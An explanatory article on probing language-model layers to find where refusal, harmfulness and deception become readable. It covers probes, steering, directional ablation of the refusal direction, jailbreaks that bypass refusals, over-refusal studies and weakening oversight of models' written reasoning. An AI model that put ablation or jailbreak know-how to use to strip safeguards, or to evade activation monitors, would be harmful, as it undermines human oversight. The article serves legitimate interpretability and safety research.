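# Where in a Language Model's Layers the Intent to Refuse or Deceive Becomes Readable

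## Layers, token positions and probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer works on long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these recordings to find out what information they contain. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early studies tested whether probes could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. Researchers now also use probes to study safety, testing whether they can detect that a request is harmful, that the model will refuse it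 or that the model is about to lie. Probes can detect some of this in the middle layers, before the model has produced a word of its answer.

Interest in reading intent from a model's layers comes partly from problems with a more familiar kind of oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that developers typically have a second model review that text together with the first model's actions. The report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. One such change is that frontier models increasingly solve hard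 problems without visible reasoning, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable, and they name activations as another thing to monitor. This is a reason to try probes, which need only access to the activations, but it doesn't show that probes work well enough.

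### From a prompt to a first word

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model begins by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the layer then makes two additions:

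$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The upper equation contains the attention update, which brings in information from other tokens. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ can use only that position and earlier ones. The MLP update, computed by a small network inside the layer called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the information at each token separately. Both equations leave out some steps, chiefly the encoding of word order and a rescaling step called layer normalization.

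Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so what an early layer writes can survive to the end unless a later layer cancels it. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the main benefit of the design, because no layer has to recompute what earlier ones computed. Adding to the same stream also means that all layers write into a common space, so a direction found at one layer may mean something at others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on this point.

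After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one number per word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the first word of the answer comes only from the result at the last position of the prompt.

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass. No position depends on a later one, so layer 1 can process all the tokens in parallel, then layer 2, and so on. Generation is slower because the model has to pick a token, append it to the text and run all the layers for the new position before it can pick the next token. At each new position, attention can use stored results from all the earlier ones.

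A probe can use only information from the tokens up to its position. For example, the requests "How do I sharpen a knife" and "How do I sharpen a knife to threaten my neighbour" produce identical activations at the word "knife", at every layer, because later words cannot affect them. No probe at that position could tell the two requests apart. Within a pass, results also move only from earlier layers to later ones, so what a late layer computes at one position can reach the early layers only through the token the model emits. Written reasoning gets around this limit and leaves text that others can read, but a model needs less of it the more it can do in a single pass.

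### The chat template

Before a chat model receives a user's request, the software wraps it in a fixed template of special markers and labels that show who is speaking. The table below shows a seven-token request in the template of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, with the markers described in words. The numbering leaves out any marker at the very start of the text.

| Position | Token | Role |
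|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a turn | template |
| 2 | "user" | template |
| 3 | line break | template |
| 4–9 | How, do, I, sharpen, a, knife | request |
| 10 | ? | **last token of the request** |
| 11 | marker that closes the turn | post-instruction, −5 |
| 12 | line break | post-instruction, −4 |
| 13 | marker that opens a turn | post-instruction, −3 |
| 14 | "model" | post-instruction, −2 |
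| 15 | line break | post-instruction, −1 |

Positions 11 to 15 are the post-instruction tokens, the fixed template tokens between the user's request and the model's first word. Researchers often count them backwards from the end, as in the right-hand column. The model predicts its first word from position 15.

These tokens are convenient places to measure because they are the same whatever the user asks. If the activations at the word "model" differ between a harmful request and a harmless one, the difference must have arrived through attention from earlier in the prompt. The tokens also come after the complete request, so their activations can reflect how the model interprets the request as a whole. Arditi and colleagues search only these positions because they want to know how the model forms its response.

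When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning separates the end of the prompt from the start of the answer, sometimes by thousands of tokens. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, therefore define a separate position immediately before the first visible word of the answer. A claim that something is readable "before the answer" can refer to this position or to the end of the prompt.

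### Two axes and a common scale

A location in a language model therefore has two coordinates, layer and token position. Running the fifteen tokens in the table through the 18 layers of Gemma 2B gives 270 residual vectors, counting only those that enter each layer. The five post-instruction tokens account for 90 of them. "Early" can mean in a lower layer or at an earlier token, and a result can be early in one sense and late in the other. For example, the last layer at position 10 is late in depth but five tokens before the point where the answer begins.

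Layer numbers cannot be compared directly between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 10 is past the middle of Gemma 2B but only an eighth of the way up the 80-layer Llama-3 70B. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, puts the two on one scale, at 0.56 and 0.13. Some papers call the first layer 0 and others 1, and Weng and colleagues divide by the number of layers minus one, so that the last layer comes out at exactly 1. For layer 12 of 32, that gives 0.39 instead of 0.38, a difference too small to affect most comparisons. Layers at the same relative depth in two models may not do the same job, since nothing in the architecture requires them to.

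The scale may also need adjusting for some newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Identifying a point in its computation would therefore require the pass number as well as the layer number.

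### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and compares it with a threshold. To build one, a researcher collects two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on each prompt, and saves the activation vector $x$ at one layer and token position. Researchers commonly get the weights in one of two ways.

Logistic regression learns them. The probe computes

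$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $p$ the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The difference-in-means direction needs no training of this kind. One takes the average activation $\mu$ over the harmful prompts and the average $\nu$ over the harmless ones, and subtracts:

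$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \text{score}(x) = r \cdot x$$

Arditi and colleagues compute their averages from 128 prompts of each kind.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations had two components instead of thousands. Three harmful training prompts give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), whose mean is (4, 2). Three harmless ones give (0, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose mean is (1, 3). The direction is then $r$ = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1), and the score of any activation $(a, b)$ is $3a - b$. The two means score 10 and 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 5. Six prompts that were not used to find the direction give the following results.

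| New prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| harmful A | (4, 1) | 11 |
| harmful B | (3, 2) | 7 |
| harmful C | (2, 2) | 4 |
| harmless D | (3, 3) | 6 |
| harmless E | (1, 1) | 2 |
| harmless F | (0, 2) | −2 |

With the threshold at 5, the probe catches A and B, misses C and wrongly flags D. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is one in three. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 6.5 the probe no longer flags D, and at 3 it catches all three harmful prompts but still flags D.

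Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare probes without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The same direction would have had an AUROC of 1 on the six training prompts.

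That gap between old and new prompts is a much bigger problem in a real model. With 4,000 components per activation and 256 training prompts, logistic regression can almost always find weights that separate the two groups perfectly, even when the labels are random. A probe's score on its own training data is therefore almost no evidence that it will work on new prompts. Difference-in-means has less freedom to fit chance patterns, because the two averages completely determine its direction. However, it ignores how the activations scatter around their averages, which logistic regression can use.

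Besides probing the residual stream, Weng and colleagues train separate probes on the attention update and the MLP update before the model adds them to the stream. An update may carry plenty of information about harm without making the stream easier to classify, if the stream already held the same information. A high AUROC at any of these places shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

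### Logit lens, steering and ablation

The logit lens requires no labelled examples. It skips the later layers and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to the residual stream at a middle layer. This ranks possible next words by the scores they receive at that layer. At the last token of a prompt, comparing these rankings across layers shows how words that typically open a refusal rise or fall relative to words that open a compliant answer. The method assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the final layer. When they do not, the ranking can be meaningless, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

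Steering, unlike probes and lenses, changes the model's computation by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues add the difference-in-means vector $r$ to the activation $x$ at every token position in the layer the vector came from, giving $x' = x + r$. In the invented example, steering moves harmless prompt E from (1, 1) to (4, 0) and raises its score from 2 to 12, well within the harmful range. The experimenter then lets the model continue and checks whether its answer changes.

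Directional ablation is the opposite operation. It removes from each activation whatever part of it lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Harmful prompt A moves from (4, 1) to (0.7, 2.1), and its score drops from 11 to exactly 0. Every other prompt, harmful or not, also scores 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every token position in every layer, both at the start of the layer and after the attention update, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in.

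## What it means to say that a layer holds an intent

The claim that a model "has decided to refuse by layer 12" could mean any of four things. First, a probe may be able to predict refusals from the activations at layer 12 but not from those at any earlier layer. Layer 12 would then be the first readable layer, the earliest layer at which a probe beats its controls. Second, probes may work at many layers but score highest at layer 12. Third, changing the activations at layer 12 may turn refusals into answers, which suggests that the model uses something there. Fourth, such changes may work at layer 12 but at no later layer. Layer 12 would then be the last effective layer, the latest layer at which an intervention still changes the outcome.

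Researchers test which information a model uses by steering, ablating or patching its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.

### One model, four layers

The table below gives invented results for a 32-layer chat model. At every fourth layer, researchers train a probe to predict refusals and test it on new prompts. They also score those prompts along 1,000 random directions, and the third column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of those directions exceed. In a separate experiment, they subtract the refusal direction from one layer at a time and record how far the refusal rate falls. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changes the rate by up to 2 percentage points.

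| Layer | Probe AUROC | Random-direction limit | Fall in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 61 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 18 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0 |

Refusal becomes readable at layer 8 and is most readable at layer 28. Steering works best at layer 16 and stops working after layer 20. Someone who steered only at layer 28, because refusal is most readable there, would wrongly conclude that steering cannot stop this model from refusing. These layer numbers also depend on the experiment. More test prompts would narrow the spread of the random directions and might make refusal readable at layer 4, and stronger steering might still work at layer 24.

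*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Steering worked best around layer 19. The probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, the logit lens first placed the emotion word among the top 50 candidates at layer 23, and the probe peaked at layer 27. Adding the direction for joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random direction. In two other models, the peaks for probing and steering were 10 and 9 layers apart, and in one of them the probe peaked first.

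The layers where an intent is easiest to read can also be the layers where steering works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, steering against refusal worked better where the refusal direction more clearly separated harmful from benign prompts, with a correlation of 0.945. A probe's best layer is therefore a reasonable first guess at where to intervene, but the intervention has to be tested separately.

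### From a successful probe to a decision

The inference from "a probe succeeds at layer k" to "the model has decided by layer k" needs four premises:

1. At layer k, a probe distinguishes requests that the model will refuse from requests that it will answer.
2. The probe does this by picking up the coming refusal, or a judgement that leads to it, rather than some other difference between the two sets of requests.
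3. Later layers use this information to produce the refusal.
4. Nothing in the later layers could still change the outcome.

A good score on new prompts supports only the first of these. Even a perfect score would not be surprising, because if the model always picks the most probable word, the prompt alone determines the answer, and everything needed to predict a refusal is present before layer 1 runs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from activations that keep all the information in the input. A linear probe is a weak classifier, so its success is more informative. It shows that something correlated with refusal has a simple form at layer k, though that something could still be the wording of the request.

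### Wording, topic and format

Maskey, Dras and Naseem encountered this problem in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (March 2026). They studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task because the text sounds dangerous, for example by refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, five kinds of task and trained three probes at every layer.

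A probe that identified the task in a prompt was about 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by layer 6, but this was easy because all the prompts for one task shared a template. A probe that separated over-refusals from answered prompts improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. A third probe, which distinguished mistaken from justified refusals, was almost perfectly accurate from layer 1. Maskey and colleagues suspected that it was picking up vocabulary, since the harmful instructions used different words and came from different datasets. Its early accuracy therefore may not mean that the model distinguishes the two types of refusal after so little processing.

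They therefore tried patching individual attention heads, the parallel units that together produce a layer's attention update. On a prompt that the model refused, they replaced one head's output with the same head's output on a prompt that the model answered. The three strongest heads, in layers 29 and 30, each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads flipped any of the 10 justified refusals. These small effects came late in the network, far from layer 1.

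The small effect probably means that many heads contribute, because steering at layer 30 alone cut over-refusals from 55% to about 18%. Other interventions suggest that justified refusals and over-refusals do differ inside the model. Removing the general refusal direction cut justified refusals from 65% to 20% but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. Steering fitted to each task eliminated over-refusals, while the model still refused 30% of the harmful prompts.

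An easy way to check whether a probe could be relying on wording is to train a classifier on the words alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, while a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless sentences, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. It recovered to between 83% and 100% after GPT-4o rephrased the sentences. The probes had evidently learned phrasing, but phrasing gave the right answer throughout their training data, so the result doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm.

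Differences in topic can be similarly misleading. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Schwarz that AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one on the same topic. However, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), harm probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

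To rule out format as the reason a probe succeeds, researchers can vary format independently of what the probe is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses test questions and ordinary requests, with both kinds written in a rigid benchmark style and in a casual one. A probe that tracks only style will misclassify the casual test questions and the benchmark-style ordinary requests.

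### Control tasks and random directions

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task while probing ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

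| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned random tags almost as well. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to recover from layer 1, which helps a probe that relies on memorization.

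*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorizing, and that low selectivity does not show that information is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's score on random tags reflects only the probe, because a probe that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74% on them.

Random directions are a simpler baseline, and they can separate the groups surprisingly well. In the six-prompt example from the previous section, the difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.89. Scoring each prompt by its first component alone, which doesn't use the labels, gives 0.83, counting a tie as half. When two groups differ in many components at once, many arbitrary directions separate them, though some rank them in reverse and have an AUROC well below 0.5.

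*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, August 2026) showed how badly this can mislead. Yen changed a year in each of several biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to split them into single claims. When the instructions allowed corrections, the model sometimes wrote the true year from memory. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on question-answering examples, where a passage contradicted the model's memory, could detect these corrections without retraining.

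Across layers 8 to 28, the probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.96 in one comparison and from 0.29 to 0.97 in another. At layer 28, the last, the probe scored 0.98 at separating 108 claims with the true year from 62 with the altered one. But the middle 95% of random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. The score at any one layer barely changed when Yen had the model produce the claims again, but this isn't evidence of a signal, because a fixed random direction would also score about the same each time.

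### Choosing a layer on held-out data

Reporting the best score from many layers biases it upward. If all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best layer would score about 0.94 on average. Held-out layer selection avoids this bias by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used only training data to choose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, and chose the layers for steering separately.

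The bias is sometimes small. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that AUROC varied little from three-eighths of the depth upward. When the best direction at each layer was selected on one held-out split and scored on another, the chosen layer stayed within 0.006 of the best one. When layers score this similarly, the exact position of the best layer means very little.

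Choosing a layer on held-out data also fails if the data is split carelessly. Yen's training examples came in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance, when the pairs were split between training and test data, and 56% when each pair was kept together. Held-out selection also helps little when the probe will be used on different data from the data used to choose the layer. Yen's original selection rules picked layer 20, where the probe scored only 0.63 on the altered years.

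### Information that the model does not use

The information a probe finds may play no part in the model's behaviour, even if it is the right information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was much narrower, at 12% against 9%, so the probe-only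 features did affect some answers.

A model can use the same information for one purpose and not for another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) read moral content from OLMo-3 with perfect accuracy. Patching 16 directions that carry this content reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar patch reproduced 79% of the effect on moral judgements and 85% of the effect on refusal. The OLMo-3 result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the only confidence interval Reblitz-Richardson calculated for the difference includes zero.

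Information may also be present before the model can act on it. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that harmfulness was readable at shallow depth in the looped model Ouro-1.4B, before the direction that produces refusals had settled.

A failed intervention or a failed probe is inconclusive. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and left behaviour unchanged, while steering across a range of layers changed the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model in which middle-layer activations at the objects affected the model's count of them, although probes could barely read the count there. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce that behaviour in some other way. Ablation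 tests ordinary use more closely because it only removes what is already in the activations.

### When the outcome is settled

Since the prompt can fix the answer from the start, "settled" has meaning only relative to an intervention, and the choice of intervention matters a great deal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) took two versions of a prompt and copied activations at the last two positions from one into the other, in a 64-layer model. Up to layer 24, this closed at most 3% of the gap between the two versions' first-word scores, and the effect levelled off from about layer 51. Copying at the last layer closed the whole gap, as it must, because those activations directly determine the first word. By this test, the last layer at which the intervention has an effect would be the final layer in every model.

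Replacing the whole state is better suited to finding the earliest layer at which that state is enough to produce the outcome. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) took a model that fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse and copied in the original model's activations, one layer at a time. It recorded the shallowest layer at which refusals returned to at least half of the highest level that patching could restore. Half is arbitrary, but refusals returned abruptly as the patched layer got deeper, so the exact threshold mattered little.

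A narrower intervention can show when the outcome stops depending on a particular input. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson could reduce the model's tendency to refuse by patching out harmful content at layers 8 to 14, but not at layer 16, which the paper calls the model's read layer. Patching harmful content in at layer 16 still increased the tendency to refuse, so the model's refusals were settled by then, but its willingness to answer could still change. In OLMo-3, patching harmful content out at the read layer still reduced the tendency to refuse.

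What a model will do can also remain undecided after the last layer has run at the end of the prompt. When the model reasons in writing, later tokens can change the outcome, and *The Point of No Return* (2026) places the commitment to deceive at a particular sentence of the reasoning.

### Whether "intent" is a fair word

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defends a purely functional use of mental terms. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. Researchers can test for this without taking a view on consciousness. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), for instance, examines whether a single number representing a model's belief can predict its responses to many different prompts.

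By this standard, a readout needs more than a high AUROC on one dataset to establish an intent to refuse. It should also predict refusals when the wording and circumstances change. A readable layer is not necessary, however. Smith and colleagues allow that a model might fit the description of a deceiver without any accessible internal representation of deceiving. Philosophers who hold a representational view disagree, because they think a belief requires some internal structure that corresponds to its content. Probes are more directly relevant to that view.

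The case against the word "intent" is partly historical. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers believed that chimpanzees were producing sentences until Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, take the risk of scheming seriously, and for that reason ask for control conditions, explicit null hypotheses and less use of mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. Calling a probe an intent detector when it tracks vocabulary would repeat the ape researchers' mistake. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence that these models have the intentionality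 or agency that people attribute to them.

The dispute matters little for refusal, because "intent to refuse" can mean a state that predicts refusal and whose removal prevents it. Deception is harder, because the same false answer can have different causes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model probably has a conditioned response, like a dog that has learned to whine at the door to be let into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs in order to make the opponent believe something false.

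To tell these apart, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. This is difficult with language models, whose apparent beliefs shift with the prompt and whose goals, if they have any, are uncertain. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes although it represents them as false, because this does not require identifying a goal. A deceptive plan is a disposition to mislead in pursuit of some end, and it is present before the deceptive output. A probe that detects knowing falsehoods therefore does not necessarily detect a plan.

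## Where the harmfulness of a request becomes readable

A harmfulness judgement is an internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, regardless of whether the model responds with a refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so on typical prompts a probe for harm and a probe for refusal would give the same readings. The readings would differ only when the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

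| Request | Response | A harm probe should read | A refusal probe should read |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refuses | high | high |
| harmless | answers | low | low |
| **harmful** | **answers** | **high** | **low** |
| **harmless** | **refuses** | **low** | **high** |

A cautious model might refuse a harmless request such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" come from datasets, so they reflect people's views about what a model should refuse.

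### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to compare the last token of the request with the last post-instruction token. In the knife example from the first section, these are the question mark at position 10 and the line break at position 15. The model can attend to the whole request from either position. But deleting the post-instruction tokens made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, which suggested that something important to refusal happens between the two positions.

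Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded requests into the four groups in the table. At each layer, they took the refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones as two reference clusters, and asked which cluster each mistake was closer to. One of their measures was

$$s(h) = \cos(h, C_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, C_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where $h$ is an activation, each $C$ is a cluster, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the model groups requests by harmfulness, the harmful requests it accepted should score high and the harmless ones it refused should score low. If it groups them by its coming response, the scores should be the other way round.

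The models' mistakes (harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused) grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by response at the last post-instruction token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports scores, averaged over the middle layers, for the remaining post-instruction tokens and a few tokens before them. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

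The clusters alone leave two other explanations open. Zhao and colleagues raise one themselves, that the last post-instruction token might also encode harmfulness, but wrongly. A model that answered a harmful request because it mistook it for a harmless one would produce the same pattern. The other is that harmful requests could cluster at their last token, whether or not the model accepted them, if they came from similar datasets and tended to end in the same way. Post-instruction tokens don't have this problem because they are the same for every prompt.

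### The reply inversion test

To find out what each position contributes, Zhao and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions, one for harmfulness at the last token of the request and one for refusal at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama 2 model, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real. However, a low cosine doesn't show that the directions mean different things, because a model could encode the same idea differently at different tokens.

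Ordinary steering doesn't settle the matter either. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore designed a test in which a harmful request calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one calls for a refusing word:

1. Restate a request as something that a user wants to do, such as making a cake.
2. Ask whether this prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
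3. Record the model's answer without steering.
4. Ask again while steering along one of the two directions, and see whether the answer changes.

A direction that makes the model treat a request as more harmful should push its answer towards "Certainly". A direction that merely brings out refusing words should push it towards "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
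|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bottom right cell is the most informative. Adding the refusal direction leads the model to answer that a request about making a bomb could not cause harm, whereas a stronger perception of harm would have the opposite effect. The harmfulness direction cannot simply push the model towards the word "Certainly", because it leads to refusals in an ordinary conversation. The simplest explanation for both results is that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request.

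A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" is not a true refusal here, because it answers the question and a refusal would decline to answer. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has not caused a refusal, which might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its function, bringing out words with a refusing meaning, and that the context determines which words. If the prompt did not ask for "Certainly" or "No", they expected mixed results, with the steered model either ignoring the question and declining or still saying something like "No".

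According to this reply, the refusal direction affects word choice more than any decision to decline, which is a large concession. As the reader acknowledged, this doesn't affect the case for a separate harmfulness direction, because that case rests on the change from "No" to "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues also examined jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Refusal readings were low for jailbreaks overall, but harmfulness readings stayed high for some types, so these jailbreaks seem to work without making the model represent the request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) also describes separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to answer. If so, harmfulness readings may not stay high under every attack. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely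 changed these readings, which encouraged them to build a detector called Latent Guard on the same signal.

### From the first layers to the middle

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, that models distinguish harmful requests very early in the network. They took harmful questions from three public datasets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones. They ran both sets through models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained two simple classifiers on the last position at every layer. Accuracy was near chance on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, but approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no training in refusing, gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that later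 safety training connects these concepts to refusals.

They also gave the classifiers the harder task of telling ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts apart. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a linear classifier was 31% accurate on the embeddings, 85% after the first layer and 99% after the sixth. The classifier needed more layers in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, where it was 72% accurate after the first and 97% after the sixth.

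In the chat format, the last position holds the same template token for every prompt, so its embedding is always identical and no classifier can do better than chance on it. Zhou and colleagues take the poor result on the embeddings as proof that their classifiers were not overfitting, but any classifier would have failed there. One layer later, attention has brought in information from the request, and a classifier that had learned only a list of alarming words could already do well. The jump in accuracy shows when information reaches that token, which may be long before the model represents the meaning of the request. Weng and colleagues likewise trace the early harm signal to attention.

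Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On held-out data, probes on the attention update averaged 90% accuracy, and those on the residual stream averaged 89%. Accuracy was high throughout the network apart from a dip at layer 2, so by this measure harmfulness is readable at almost every layer.

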